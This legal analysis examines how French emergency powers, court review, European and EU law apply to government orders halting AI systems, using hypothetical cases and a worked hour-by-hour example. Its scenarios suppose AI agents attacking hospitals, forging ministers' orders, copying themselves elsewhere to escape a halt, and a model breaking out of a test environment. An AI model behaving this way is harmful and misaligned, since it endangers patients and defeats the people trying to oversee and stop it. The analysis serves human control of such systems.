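Article 16 lets the President take "the measures required by these circumstances" but doesn't list them. In 2012 a Communist deputy, Candelier, asked the Prime Minister what they could be (*Question écrite n° 136*). The government replied four years later, describing the safeguards but naming no measures.

In practice the President can take both measures that normally require a statute and those the Prime Minister normally takes by decree. A President could ban a type of AI agent, make it a crime to run one, and order every large data centre in France to disconnect. The President could also cut off a chatbot that has nothing to do with terrorism, even though article 11 of the 1955 law doesn't allow this.

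The main limit is that the measures must aim to give the constitutional authorities the means to do their job again as soon as possible. An order to stop AI agents that were cutting ministers off from the administration would meet that test, but an order against a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice would not, even if the President issued both on the same day. Chevallier considered using Article 16 to solve everyday problems a constitutional form of misuse of power.

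The President can't use Article 16 to amend the Constitution. A President who tried would risk removal from office by Parliament, according to *L'article 16 et les antagonismes constitutionnels issus de la Révolution* (Saint-Bonnet, 2014).

### The generals' putsch and the five months that followed

During the night of 21 to 22 April 1961, a group of generals seized power in Algiers to keep Algeria French. On 22 April, de Gaulle declared a state of emergency and consulted the Conseil constitutionnel about Article 16.

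The Conseil constitutionnel's *Avis du 23 avril 1961* (1961) found that the rebels were usurping the state's authority and issuing measures that only Parliament or the government could take. They had also detained the highest civil and military authorities in Algeria. The Conseil concluded that the constitutional authorities could not function "in a regular way". Chevallier pointed out that this is a looser test than "interrupted". The Conseil could have found that the authorities' functioning was interrupted in Algeria alone, and he believed it chose the broader wording on purpose.

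De Gaulle invoked the article on 23 April, less than two days after the revolt began. Chevallier lists 16 general decisions that he took under it, although Revue Politique et Parlementaire counts 18. They included:

- extending the state of emergency until further notice
- raising the normal limit on police custody from five days to fifteen
- allowing the authorities to intern people who took part in subversion or encouraged it
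- banning publications that supported subversion
- creating two special military courts

Of these decisions, the ban on publications comes closest to an order cutting off an AI service. None of them stopped an industry or a machine.

The revolt collapsed within days, but de Gaulle kept his powers until 29 September. Chevallier suggests two reasons: terrorism continued, with de Gaulle himself narrowly escaping an attack, and the Conseil's broad wording allowed him to argue that institutions under a latent threat were not functioning regularly. Chevallier accepts that the President was entitled to make this judgment but finds the delay abnormal, since nothing prevented the institutions from working once the rebels had surrendered. Saint-Bonnet reports that the delay shocked most legal scholars and even some of de Gaulle's supporters.

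Some measures lasted even longer. On 29 September de Gaulle kept the internment powers, the ban on publications and the special criminal procedure in force until 15 July 1962. The military courts were to continue until a date set by statute. Chevallier thought the government should have asked Parliament for new laws on internment, publications and criminal procedure. An AI operator therefore couldn't assume its machines would restart on the day the President gave up the powers.

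Parliament had little influence over the use of Article 16. It met in September 1961 to discuss farming, and de Gaulle told the government that Parliament could not pass laws outside its ordinary session. Seventy-two deputies then proposed a motion of censure, which would have brought down the government. The Conseil constitutionnel said it had no power to decide whether the motion was admissible, and Jacques Chaban-Delmas, the president of the Assemblée, rejected it. He reasoned that while Parliament could not pass laws, the government could not stake its survival on a bill, as it normally can, so deputies had to give up their right to bring the government down to keep the two in balance.

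His ruling applied only outside ordinary sessions. Parliament's ordinary session now runs from October to June, so the same gap would arise only in summer.

### What the courts can review

Several people challenged de Gaulle's decision of 3 May 1961 to create the second military court, and the Conseil d'État ruled on the challenge in the Rubin de Servens case on 2 March 1962. *La justiciabilité des actes de l'administration* (Guillaumin, 2026) reproduces the judgment, which is a few paragraphs long.

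The judges classed the decision to invoke Article 16 as an act of government, a category of highly political decisions that no French court reviews. They therefore refused to review its legality or how long it stayed in force. Whether a court can review an individual measure taken under the article depends on the measure's subject. Article 34 of the Constitution lists the subjects reserved for statute, and Article 37 leaves the rest to regulation. The rules of a criminal court fall under Article 34, so the judges treated the decision of 3 May as legislation and said they had no jurisdiction over it.

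A measure on a subject left to regulation therefore remains open to challenge. There is no known example, because the judges treated every presidential decision they examined as a matter for statute.

Another case from 1962 shows that whether judges can review a measure depends on its legal basis. In April voters had approved a law allowing de Gaulle to carry out the Algerian peace agreements by ordinance, and he used this power to create another special military court. The Conseil d'État annulled the ordinance in October in the Canal case. The law had only extended the President's regulatory power, so the ordinance was an administrative act that the judges could review.

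Courts could not review most AI halts ordered under Article 16. Suppose the President banned companies from running autonomous agents until the government's networks were working again, and set a prison sentence for breaches. The ban would be exempt from review because it would restrict basic freedoms and create a crime, and Article 34 reserves both for statute. A company could contest a regulatory measure, such as one shortening the notice that a decree requires before officials can change a telecoms network.

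The operator could still challenge the official's decision to apply the ban to its site. In the 1964 d'Oriano case, the Conseil d'État reviewed an individual measure applying one of de Gaulle's decisions. The operator could therefore argue that the prefect had mistaken an ordinary booking program for an autonomous agent, but the judge would treat the ban itself like a statute.

Since 2010, parties to a court case have also been able to ask the Conseil constitutionnel to strike down a "legislative provision" that infringes their rights. Some scholars think this covers legislative measures taken under Article 16, but no court has decided whether it does. If they are right, the Conseil constitutionnel would be ruling on a measure about which it had already advised the President in private. In March 2017 it objected to a similar double role for the Conseil d'État.

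French courts still apply the act-of-government doctrine. In March 2025 the Tribunal des conflits, which settles disputes over jurisdiction, held that no court could review a defence council decision barring Israeli companies from showing certain weapons at a trade fair near Paris. The European Court of Human Rights had accepted the doctrine in April 2024, partly because French judges interpret it narrowly. But both cases concerned foreign relations, so an operator could still argue before the European Court that this acceptance does not extend to five unreviewed months of exceptional powers at home.

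### The 2008 amendment

Until 2008 only the President decided when the exceptional powers ended. In 1993 a committee chaired by the jurist Georges Vedel proposed letting the Conseil constitutionnel declare that the conditions for using them were no longer met and set the date each measure would lapse.

Parliament adopted something weaker. After 30 days, the president of either chamber, 60 deputies or 60 senators can ask the Conseil whether the conditions still hold. After 60 days, the Conseil examines the question without being asked, and it can do so again at any time after that. In each case it gives a public opinion, which the President may ignore. Had these rules existed in 1961, the first request could have come in late May and the automatic review in late June, three months before de Gaulle stopped using Article 16.

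Robert Badinter, a former president of the Conseil constitutionnel, opposed the amendment in the Sénat, arguing that Parliament should make such a decision itself rather than hand it to a court. Saint-Bonnet thinks this argument deserved more attention. He adds that a court's opinion is unnecessary when everyone agrees about the danger, and looks partisan when the country is divided. A court also has little chance of winning a public dispute with a President who claims to be saving the nation.

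This is somewhat too pessimistic, because an unfavourable opinion would give deputies a respectable reason to start proceedings to remove the President, even though it would not bring any servers back online. But an AI operator could lose a month of business before anyone was entitled to request an opinion.

### Should France keep Article 16?

De Gaulle defended Article 16 with two examples. In June 1940, as Germany was defeating France, President Albert Lebrun had no exceptional powers to preserve the Republic, and Marshal Pétain took over. President René Coty also lacked such powers in May 1958, when the army in Algeria defied Paris. De Gaulle thought most presidents would hesitate in such a crisis, so the Constitution had to oblige them to act.

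François Mitterrand called Article 16 an offence against democratic rules in 1964. As President, he proposed abolishing it in March 1993, when his party was about to lose its majority and the bill had no chance of passing. The left-wing party La France insoumise also wants to repeal it. *Amendement n° 2* (Léaument, Abomangoli and colleagues, 2024) argues that France got through the terrorist attacks and the pandemic without the article, that the state of emergency and the state of siege are sufficient, and that nothing restrains a President who wants to abuse the article. The party proposed repeal again in 2026, in an amendment published on the Assemblée nationale's website.

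Abuse of these powers is plausible. In a fictional account published by Revue Politique et Parlementaire in 2024, Macron invokes Article 16 because he can't work with a government led by the far right. He declares that political deadlock has interrupted the functioning of the institutions, and no judge can contradict him.

The argument from the attacks and the pandemic is less convincing, because neither crisis interrupted the regular functioning of the constitutional public authorities, which Article 16 requires. The state of emergency and the state of siege both require a meeting of the Council of Ministers, so neither could be declared if ministers couldn't meet. Surviving officials could then still rely on the doctrine of exceptional circumstances, as improvised local authorities did in 1940, but they would have to guess what a judge might later accept.

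A better answer is to limit how long the measures last. *Amendement n° CL247* (Adam, 2018) proposed that once Parliament could sit normally, legislative measures taken under Article 16 would lapse 60 days after publication unless Parliament ratified them. Adam did not defend it in committee, so nobody debated it. Under this rule, de Gaulle would have needed Parliament's approval to keep his military courts past early summer. A legislative measure halting AI would at least need the same approval to stay in force, even if no court could hear the operator's case.

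### The state of siege

Under Article 36 of the Constitution, the Council of Ministers can declare a state of siege by decree, but only Parliament can extend it beyond twelve days. The Defence Code allows this only when a foreign war or an armed insurrection poses an imminent danger. No government has declared a state of siege since the Second World War.

Declaring a state of siege transfers police powers from the civil authorities to the army, which can then search homes day and night, make people hand over weapons, and ban publications and meetings that it thinks threaten public order. Military courts can also try some offences. The government can't apply a state of siege and a state of emergency in the same area.

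Case A, where AI agents in a French data centre are disrupting hospitals and communications, would not qualify for a state of siege, because agents acting alone are neither a foreign army nor armed insurgents. It could qualify if a foreign state used the agents as part of a war, but the powers granted still wouldn't include shutting down a computer. Soldiers could guard the building, but the government can arrange that without a state of siege.

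### What an AI attack would have to do to the state

Case A as it stands does not meet the interruption condition, because ministers can still meet, Parliament can vote and the President can sign decrees, however many hospitals have closed their emergency departments. The government's own computers could fail without changing this. As souveraine.tech notes of officials who lose access to their servers, a computer breakdown becomes a matter for Article 16 only when the constitutional authorities can no longer function.

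| Effect of the attack | Is the interruption condition met? |
|---|---|
| Hospitals and telephone networks fail in several regions | No, because the government and Parliament still work |
| Ministries lose email and electronic signatures | No, because ministers can meet and sign on paper |
| Agents send prefects and police convincing false orders in ministers' names | Arguably, if officials can no longer tell which orders are real |
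| Ministers can't reach the administration and Parliament can't meet for several days | Probably |

The false orders are the most interesting case because they resemble what happened in Algiers, where the rebels of 1961 issued orders that only the lawful authorities could give. If agents impersonated ministers so well that prefects stopped obeying Paris, the Conseil constitutionnel could find, as it did then, that the authorities could not function regularly. But one forged message that officials detected within an hour would not be enough. The rebels also held Algiers by force, whereas a minister can often expose a forgery with a telephone call or television appearance.

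In Case B, where the service runs abroad, the machines' location does not affect the two conditions, but it limits what the President can achieve. A foreign operator could ignore a decision under Article 16 as easily as it could ignore a prefect's letter. The President could order French network operators to cut international connections, but that might disrupt the government's own communications and so work against the purpose of the article.

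Article 16 is not available in Case C, where experts predict that a training run in France will be dangerous. It applies only when the constitutional public authorities can no longer function normally, and a prediction does not meet that condition, even if every expert agrees with it. The article would become relevant only after the model had done the damage that the government was trying to prevent.

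### Would the order still reach the machines?

The interruption condition also creates a practical problem in Case A. If an attack has cut the government off from its own administration, the President may have no reliable way to send a halt order. The operator might mistake a real order for another forgery. Officials might not know which data centre to visit, because the specialists tracing the attack would depend on the same damaged networks. By the time the President had the legal power to stop the agents, they could have copied themselves to machines elsewhere.

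Article 16 could still be useful despite this strong objection. The President could send an officer with a signed order to a data centre near Paris, where technicians could disconnect the cables by hand. Radio and television might still work. Even a late order could keep the machines off while the government rebuilt its networks, which is the kind of purpose Article 16 requires.

In the first hours, though, a prefect's ordinary powers are more useful, because a prefect near the site can use article L. 2215-1 without waiting for Paris or having to show that the Republic has stopped functioning. A government that planned to rely on Article 16 would have to let the attack get worse before it could act.

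## How the courts would review a halt order

An AI operator can challenge a halt order in court as soon as it receives one, although the courts can't review most measures the President takes under Article 16. Going to court doesn't suspend the order, so the servers stay off until a judge intervenes or the state lifts the halt. The operator therefore needs a quick ruling, but the quickest procedure has the strictest conditions.

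### The four routes

A law of 30 June 2000 created the two urgent procedures that matter most here. The Conseil d'État's *Les procédures d'urgence devant le juge administratif français* sets out their conditions. The other two ways to challenge a halt order are an ordinary action to annul it and a question to the Conseil constitutionnel about whether the statute that authorises it is constitutional.

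| Route | What the applicant must show | Time to a ruling | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48-hour application (*référé-liberté*) | Urgency, and a serious and manifestly unlawful breach of a fundamental freedom by a public body | 48 hours | Any measure needed to protect the freedom |
| Application to suspend (*référé-suspension*) | Urgency, and serious doubt about the order's legality, with an annulment action already filed | Usually a few weeks | Suspension, until the annulment ruling at the latest |
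| Annulment action | That the order is unlawful | Months | The order disappears, normally from the day it was made |
| Constitutional question | That the statute applies to the case and raises a new or serious question, and that the Conseil constitutionnel has not already upheld it | Up to six months | The provision lapses, at once or on a later date |

A challenge to a prefect's order goes first to the local administrative court, and either side can normally appeal a 48-hour ruling to the Conseil d'État. Challenges to most national regulations go straight to the Conseil d'État, which, as Lasserre notes, is both the first and the final court in those cases. An operator can therefore expect two hearings when challenging a prefect's order but only one when challenging a government decree.

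No court appears to have decided whether a prefect's power to prescribe "any useful measure" covers a server. A 48-hour application based on that point would probably fail, because a judge who finds both readings arguable can hardly call the order manifestly unlawful. But the uncertainty may amount to serious doubt about its legality, which is enough for a suspension. An operator that can survive a few weeks without income should file both applications and expect more from the one for suspension.

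The operator must also prove urgency. In 2001 the Conseil d'État accepted that a purely financial loss can justify a suspension if it is serious and immediate enough. But the judge weighs that loss against the public interest in keeping the measure, as the Conseil d'État's *TikTok en Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2024) explains. A clinic that uses the model to sort emergency calls could show immediate harm, whereas someone who can switch to another chatbot probably couldn't.

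The judge can reject a hopeless application without a hearing, for example because it isn't urgent. *Procédures de référé* (2020) also describes the judge's power to modify an urgent ruling when someone concerned brings new evidence. A government that lost could return days later with test results, and an operator could return once it had disabled its agents' internet access.

The operator normally has two months to file an annulment action, in which it can use any legal argument, including misuse of power or the rights of its users. The Conseil d'État took seven months on average to decide a case in 2021, according to its *Chiffres clés année 2021*, and the TikTok case took ten months. A one-month halt would be long over by then, but an annulment could still support a claim for compensation.

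Constitutional questions are also slow. The Conseil d'État has three months to decide whether to pass a question on, and the Conseil constitutionnel has another three to answer it. An urgent applications judge can order temporary protection in the meantime. Before a new AI statute took effect, 60 deputies or 60 senators could refer it to the Conseil constitutionnel, which would have a month to rule, or eight days if the government declared the matter urgent. An operator can't make such a referral.

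An association might instead ask the courts to force the government to halt an AI system. In October 2023, in a case brought by Amnesty International and others about discriminatory identity checks, the Conseil d'État held that judges can't set public policy in place of the public authorities. Revue du droit public (2026) devoted a symposium to this self-restraint. The association would have a better chance if it could point to a specific legal duty that the state had neglected.

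### The proportionality test and the freedoms at stake

French judges ask whether a police measure is suitable for its purpose, whether it is necessary, and whether its burdens are proportionate to its benefits. In the classic example, the Benjamin case of 1933, the mayor of Nevers had banned a lecture by the writer René Benjamin because teachers' unions threatened to protest. The Conseil d'État annulled the ban because the mayor could have kept order without it.

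In Case A, where agents in a French data centre are disrupting hospitals, suppose Anssi has traced the attack to 200 of the building's 5,000 servers. An order to isolate those 200 would be suitable if the agents were still running on them, but not if the operator had already moved the agents elsewhere. An order to disconnect the whole building would fail the necessity test if technicians could isolate the 200 just as quickly. If they needed two days, the prefect could defend disconnecting the building for those two days. The judge would still have to weigh the harm to other customers, especially if one of them was a hospital.

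Which freedom the applicant invokes also matters. The Conseil d'État has taken a broad view of what counts as a fundamental freedom in a 48-hour application, drawing on international conventions as well as the Constitution. Freedom of enterprise and the right to property both qualify, so an operator can apply even if its system never communicates with the public. But these freedoms offer weak protection in a crisis. The Conseil d'État's *Les états d'urgence* (2021), a summary of its annual study, acknowledges that freedom of enterprise was less well protected during the recent emergencies than individual liberty or the right to collective expression.

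Users can rely on a stronger freedom. In its *Avis sur une proposition de loi visant à protéger les mineurs* of January 2026, the Conseil d'État described access to online services as part of the free communication of ideas that the 1789 Declaration protects. It is less clear whether an operator can claim a model's answers as its own expression, and no French court appears to have decided this. An operator fighting a chatbot block would therefore do well to have users or an association bring a case alongside its own. In Case C, where experts predict that a training run will be dangerous, nobody outside the company is using the model, so the case would mainly concern freedom of enterprise and property rights.

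### How strictly does the Conseil d'État review emergency measures?

The best figures on such review come from the Covid-19 epidemic. According to the Conseil d'État's *Un an de recours en justice liés à la covid-19* (2021), its urgent applications judges decided 647 cases about the epidemic between 17 March 2020 and 17 March 2021. They suspended a measure or ordered a change in 51, or about 8 per cent. The court says that applicants obtained something useful in more than 200 other cases, even though the judges formally rejected their applications.

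These 200 cases include three overlapping groups. In about 50, the government improved its practices after the discussion at the hearing. In 89, the measure had already expired or the authorities had withdrawn or changed it, often because someone had sued. In about 130, the judge reminded the state of its duties or clarified them. A withdrawal would help an AI operator as much as a court order would, but a reminder that officials must lift the halt when conditions improve would leave the servers off.

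The 92 per cent rejection rate doesn't prove that the judges were deferential either, because some applicants asked for things no urgent applications judge could order, such as nationalising companies or authorising the general prescription of hydroxychloroquine, and others brought too little evidence. The successful cases are more informative. The court's examples include asylum applications, worship, protests, drones and visas for family members, but no reopening of a closed business, which fits its remark about freedom of enterprise.

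Critics were especially harsh about the first lockdown. Slama (2020), in *Privations de liberté en temps de confinement*, placed the Conseil d'État in the government's "talweg", the line water follows along a valley floor. A report published by VoxPublic called the controls ineffective and blamed Parliament and the courts. Lasserre, vice-president of the Conseil d'État, told Le Monde that judges had not screened out more cases than in earlier years.

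An article in Revue Politique et Parlementaire defends the system, arguing that judges fully review every measure taken under the health emergency and that no emergency lets the executive abolish a constitutional right. This is a fair description of the rules, but it shows little of how judges apply them when the facts are uncertain and a mistake could kill people.

Ranquet (2022), in *Le contrôle du juge administratif sur la conciliation entre libertés individuelles*, explains part of the judges' caution. In the 48-hour procedure, they take account of the authorities' means and the steps the authorities have already taken. During the mask shortage, judges refused to order the state to supply masks it didn't have. The same approach could help a government with few technical tools for stopping AI. If officials couldn't restrict one function of a model, a judge might accept that they had to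 halt the whole model. Accepting this would be reasonable in a first crisis, but much less so in a second, after the government had had time to prepare.

The court's 2021 study also recommended stronger controls from outside the court, through constitutional rules requiring the Conseil constitutionnel to review every extension of an emergency and making Parliament's voting rules stricter the longer an emergency lasts. The Constitution still contains neither rule. The study concluded that the 48-hour procedure had worked very well, though the court was assessing its own work.

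The criticism about timing is stronger than the one about bias. Judges can act within days when a breach is obvious, as they did over restrictions on worship and drone surveillance. But an AI halt would raise disputed technical facts and new legal questions, which the judge might leave for the annulment action. The operator could lose its customers before that ruling.

### Can the government's adviser judge its orders?

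The Conseil d'État often judges rules on which it has already advised. In March 2026, for example, it told the government that the conditions for declaring a security alert were precise enough. An operator might doubt that the same institution would review them afresh.

In 1995 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Luxembourg because four of the five judges in a case about milk quotas had earlier advised on the regulation in dispute. In 2006 it accepted the French system in a mining case because the advice and the lawsuit had concerned different questions. French rules now bar members who advised on an act from judging a challenge to it, and the parties can ask who took part in the advice.

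At a hearing of the Assemblée nationale, the court argued that governments should listen to it because it has experience as both judge and adviser. Its advice can also lead a government to drop an unlawful measure before it harms anyone, which may partly explain why fewer challenges succeed later. But outsiders can't easily check this because most of the court's opinions on decrees remain confidential, though governments have customarily published its opinions on their bills since 2015.

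Separating the individuals deals with personal bias, but it can't remove an institution's reluctance to contradict itself. That reluctance would matter most for a decree or statute that prolonged a halt, because a prefect's first order, written in an hour, would not have gone to the Conseil d'État for advice. In a disputed case, the urgent applications judge could sit with two colleagues instead of alone. Panthéon-Sorbonne's *L'impartialité de la juridiction administrative* argues that a panel encourages moderation and strengthens the appearance of objectivity, and an operator should ask for one.

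### Disputed and secret evidence in Case C

In Case C, the government would have a forecast and the developer would have experts who rejected it. Revue Politique et Parlementaire reports that the Conseil d'État addressed this kind of uncertainty during the epidemic, ruling that when the existence or seriousness of a health risk is uncertain, the authorities can take protective measures without waiting for full proof. The same uncertainty also normally prevents a judge from finding the manifest illegality that a 48-hour application requires.

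If judges extended this rule from health to AI, both parts of it would help a government that halted a training run. But the rule doesn't create a power to halt anything, and it doesn't protect the order in an annulment action, where the government would need to show more than a possibility of harm. Useful evidence might include tests of earlier checkpoints by INESIA, the national evaluation institute, or results showing that the model had crossed a danger threshold its developer had set.

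The judge can appoint an expert or invite a specialist to give general observations, but within 48 hours there may be time only to question both sides at a hearing. What the government knew on the day of the decision would be crucial. In July 2016 the Conseil d'État held that judges must assess an emergency search by the information the authorities had when they ordered it, regardless of what the police then found. By the same reasoning, an alarming test result after the halt would not justify an order that officials had issued on a hunch. A reassuring result would be a good reason to lift a well-founded order, but would not make it unlawful from the start.

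#### The precautionary principle

A government lawyer might also cite Article 5 of the Environment Charter, which has had constitutional force since 2005. It applies when damage that is scientifically uncertain could seriously and irreversibly affect the environment. The authorities must then assess the risk and adopt provisional, proportionate measures to prevent the damage. Taken alone, those duties could describe a short halt and a series of tests.

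The precautionary principle is a poor basis for an AI halt for two reasons. First, it concerns the environment. The Conseil d'État has applied it to environmental harm that endangers health, including in a 2013 case about a high-voltage power line and childhood leukaemia, but an attack on hospital computers doesn't harm people through the environment. A model that could help someone release a pathogen or sabotage a chemical plant would come closer to qualifying. Second, the principle doesn't extend authorities' existing powers, as the Conseil d'État held in its 2011 ruling on mobile phone masts.

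The 2013 case offers a useful standard of proof. The judges asked whether serious evidence made the risk plausible despite the scientific uncertainty, and then whether the authorities had assessed the risk properly and responded proportionately. A court could use this standard in Case C without finding that the Charter applies. One expert's warning would probably not meet it, but repeated tests by independent teams might.

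#### Classified material

The government's best evidence might come from an intelligence service. Judges accept unsigned intelligence notes, known as *notes blanches*, if the facts in them are precise and the other side can contest them. A judge could accept a note stating that a named model had broken out of a test environment on a particular date, but should give little weight to one that only called the model dangerous.

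Courts would find it harder to review a halt order if the government refused to disclose the facts at all. As a rule, judges can't rely on a document that one party hasn't seen, and they can't order the release of a defence secret. Parliament has created exceptions, chiefly for surveillance and some decisions linked to terrorism, but a forecast about a training run would not obviously fall within them. A court can ask the minister to declassify a document, but an independent commission then has two months to give an opinion, which is too long for an urgent case.

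Since a 1955 ruling, judges have been able to ask the minister for as much explanation as secrecy allows and draw their own conclusions if the answer is inadequate. The same approach should apply to a developer that withheld its test results. The government would do better to reproduce the important findings in an unclassified test than to ask a judge to trust a sealed file.

### What the European Convention on Human Rights adds

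A chatbot block restricts the freedom to receive information under Article 10 of the Convention, and stopping a company's machines restricts its property rights under the first Protocol. France may limit both rights without declaring an emergency if the limit has a basis in law and is proportionate. The European Court has given weight to whether users have alternatives. In 2014 it refused to hear a case from a Turkish user of blocked music sites, who could listen to music in other ways. The following year it accepted a case from academics who used YouTube in their work and had no real equivalent. A researcher who depended on the particular abilities of one AI model might resemble the academics.

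Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to depart from some Convention rights in a war or another emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The measures must be strictly required by the situation, and the state must inform the Council of Europe. No state can use Article 15 to permit torture, slavery or retroactive punishment. The rights most affected by an AI halt are not among those protected from derogation, so France could in principle depart from them.

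Derogating from the European Convention on Human Rights would probably add little. France notified the Council of Europe of a derogation in November 2015 and sent a parallel notice under the UN covenant on civil and political rights. *Notification en vertu du paragraphe 3 de l'article 4* (Nations Unies, 2015) mentions the rights to liberty, free movement and privacy, but not freedom of expression. In 2020 France did not derogate from the Convention for the epidemic, despite the lockdown. A government wouldn't need a derogation if its AI halt was proportionate, and would struggle to show that the situation strictly required the halt if it wasn't. In Case C it would also have to persuade the court that a forecast danger already threatened the life of the nation.

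France made a reservation when it ratified the Convention in 1974, so that the words "strictly required" would not limit the President's power under Article 16. Lawyers dispute how far this reservation is valid. In any case, an operator must exhaust its remedies in France before applying to the court in Strasbourg, where a ruling normally takes years.

### EU law and the national security exception

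EU law could restrict an order much sooner, because French judges apply it themselves. The January 2026 opinion on minors and social networks notes that the Constitution requires France to respect EU law.

The Electronic Commerce Directive protects online services established in another member state. This matters in Case B, where a service hosted abroad causes harm in France, because OpenAI and Anthropic both serve European users through Irish companies. France can restrict a particular service that seriously threatens public security or health, but it must first notify the European Commission and ask Ireland to act. In an urgent case, it can act first and notify both afterwards. The directive doesn't protect services with no establishment in the EU, or French companies such as Mistral against the French state.

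In November 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that this exception doesn't cover general rules aimed at a whole category of services. A French order that names one chatbot is therefore legally safer than a decree suspending all chatbots, even if officials believe every competing model is equally dangerous.

The Digital Services Act also limits what France can require of companies that store or carry other people's content. The Conseil d'État concluded in the same opinion that member states can't impose extra duties on platforms in the areas the Act covers. A site where users publish model weights fits the definition of a platform well, but a chatbot that writes its own answers doesn't. For social networks, the Conseil d'État suggested making it illegal for children to use them, so that the Act's procedures against illegal content would apply. Parliament could similarly ban the distribution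 of a dangerous model and rely on those procedures to have it removed.

#### Who can stop a model under the AI Act?

Under the AI Act, national market surveillance authorities can restrict or withdraw AI systems that present a risk, but the operator may have up to 15 working days to correct the problem. The Commission alone enforces the duties on providers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to require such a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Its AI Office also supervises systems that a developer builds on its own model, including most of the leading chatbots.

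An operator could argue that this rules out a French halt. According to its preamble, the Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless it expressly allows them to. On that view, a prefect who thought a model was unsafe would have to alert the Commission and wait for it to act.

The argument works against an order that only enforces the Act's standards under another name. It is much weaker in Case A, where the prefect is stopping an attack and would do the same if the software contained no AI. For Case C, the Act excludes from its scope research and development before a model reaches the market, although developers of the largest models may already have to notify the Commission during training. The government can cite this exclusion to argue that a temporary halt doesn't conflict with the Act, but the operator can reply that the preamble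 refers to "development". The EU Court of Justice has not settled the question.

#### How far national security reaches

Article 4(2) of the EU Treaty leaves national security as the sole responsibility of each member state, and the AI Act repeats that it doesn't affect this responsibility. A French government would cite both. But in October 2020, in a data retention case brought by La Quadrature du Net, the EU Court of Justice held that a state can't escape EU law merely by claiming a national security purpose. The court distinguished measures that the state carries out itself from duties that it imposes on service providers.

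By analogy, the state would have a stronger argument that EU law does not apply when its own technicians enter servers carrying out an attack, under the Defence Code, than when a minister orders an operator or internet provider to act. A judge would have to test the minister's order for proportionality, but could still find it lawful because security weighs heavily in that test.

When the data case returned to France in April 2021, the government asked the Conseil d'État to disregard the European ruling, arguing that the EU court had exceeded its powers. The Conseil d'État refused, but reserved the right to set aside an EU rule that would leave a constitutional requirement, such as safeguarding the nation's fundamental interests, without effective protection. An attack that was closing hospitals might be serious enough to justify doing so, but a forecast about an unfinished model probably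 wouldn't be, especially as EU law already allows urgent restrictions.

### When must the state pay for a halt?

If a court finds a halt unlawful, the state is normally at fault and must compensate any direct and certain loss. But it can avoid paying if it could lawfully have made the same decision. Suppose a service earns 2 million euros a day and the Prime Minister blocks it for ten days, but only the first three were justified. The operator could claim up to 14 million euros in lost income for the other seven days, less the costs it saved.

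A lawful halt can also give a right to compensation if, for everyone's benefit, it imposes a serious and exceptional loss on one company or a small group. In 1963 the Conseil d'État applied this principle to a souvenir seller in Gavarnie, in the Pyrenees, who lost customers after the mayor lawfully changed the routes for walkers and riders.

The Conseil d'État had extended the principle to statutes in 1938, in the La Fleurette case. Parliament had banned cream substitutes to protect the dairy industry, so La Fleurette had to stop making a product that nobody had shown to be dangerous. The Conseil d'État awarded the company compensation because nothing in the law indicated that Parliament wanted it alone to bear the cost. A future AI statute could expressly exclude compensation, though the operator could then argue that the exclusion was unconstitutional.

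Under these conditions, the operator in Case A would probably receive nothing, because its own machines were causing the harm. In Case B, an internet provider could claim the unusual cost of carrying out a block, but most users' losses would be too small and too widespread to qualify. The developer in Case C would have the best claim, especially if testing showed that its model was harmless. The government would reply that a company training a very powerful model should expect safety checks. A court might accept this argument for a pause of a few days but not for one of three months.

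The state could owe less compensation for halting the whole industry than for halting one company, because a burden shared by every developer is harder to call exceptional. This gives the government an incentive to choose the wider order, even though that order is harder to justify as necessary.

Operators could also claim compensation if a court later found that the statute behind the halt breached a treaty or the constitution. The Conseil d'État's *Les entretiens du contentieux du Conseil d'Etat* (2020) cites the leading rulings, Gardedieu (2007) on treaties and Paris Clichy (2019) on the constitution. A claim based on unconstitutionality can succeed only if the Conseil constitutionnel has already struck down the provision, and its decision can limit or rule out compensation. An operator that expects to claim should therefore raise the constitutional question when it contests the halt,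 and keep daily records of its losses from the start.

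## A halt order worked through from the first hour to the third month

Suppose that on Tuesday 12 January 2027, agents running in a data centre in Essonne, south of Paris, cut four hospitals off from their patient records and overload a telecoms network, as in Case A. The dates, places and numbers in this example are hypothetical, but the deadlines come from French law. A prefect halts the agents with an order under article L. 2215-1 of the general code of local authorities. That evening the government also declares a state of emergency and a security alert. The order depends on neither declaration, but each has its own deadline.

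### The first 24 hours

| Time on 12 January | Act |
|---|---|
| 3:10 a.m. | The first hospital loses its records and calls Anssi, the national cybersecurity agency |
| 7:30 a.m. | Anssi traces the attack to the data centre. The cloud provider finds that it comes from 200 of the building's 5,000 servers, which one AI operator rents |
| 9:00 a.m. | Anssi telephones the operator, which offers to disable the agents' internet tools but needs until the evening |
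| 10:15 a.m. | Anssi sends the prefect a signed note with the times, the list of servers and the operator's answer. The regional health agency confirms the effects on patients |
| 11:00 a.m. | The prefect signs a 72-hour order |
| 11:40 a.m. | Gendarmes hand it to the provider's shift manager, who signs for it. The prefecture emails it to both companies |
| 11:55 a.m. | The provider's technicians cut the 200 servers' network connections |
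| 12:30 p.m. | They freeze the programs and start copying the servers' memory and logs |
| 4:30 p.m. | The Council of Ministers adopts the decrees declaring the emergency and the alert |
| 8:00 p.m. | Both take effect |

The prefect needs Anssi's own findings because the cloud provider may prefer to blame its customer. A prefect must normally let a company comment before issuing an order against it, but can skip that step in urgent cases. The 9 a.m. call is still useful because it starts the record of milder measures.

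Technicians should cut the network first and the power last, if at all. Switching off the power would erase the servers' working memory, which may hold the only evidence of what the agents were doing, and could damage other customers' files. If the provider refuses to act, the prefect can have the work done directly and ask the president of the administrative court to impose a daily penalty.

The 15 minutes between service and disconnection are based on the assumption that the provider has already matched the attacking addresses to individual machines. The TikTok block took much longer. Measurements that La Quadrature du Net gave the court show that users could still reach the site at least 23 hours after Attal's decision.

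The evening declarations are realistic. On 15 May 2024 Attal told the Assemblée nationale that he would propose a state of emergency at a 4:30 p.m. Council of Ministers, and it took effect at 8 p.m.

### A badly drafted order and a corrected one

The prefect's staff can copy the form of earlier orders. One ordinary order, from the Haut-commissariat de la République en Nouvelle-Calédonie (2024), banned alcohol sales in the municipality of Yaté from 1 to 18 February. It includes reasons, dates, an exception and details of where to challenge it, and it makes the general commanding the gendarmerie responsible for carrying it out. It also has two articles numbered 3, which is a harmless mistake, but a wrong server number in a halt order would do harm.

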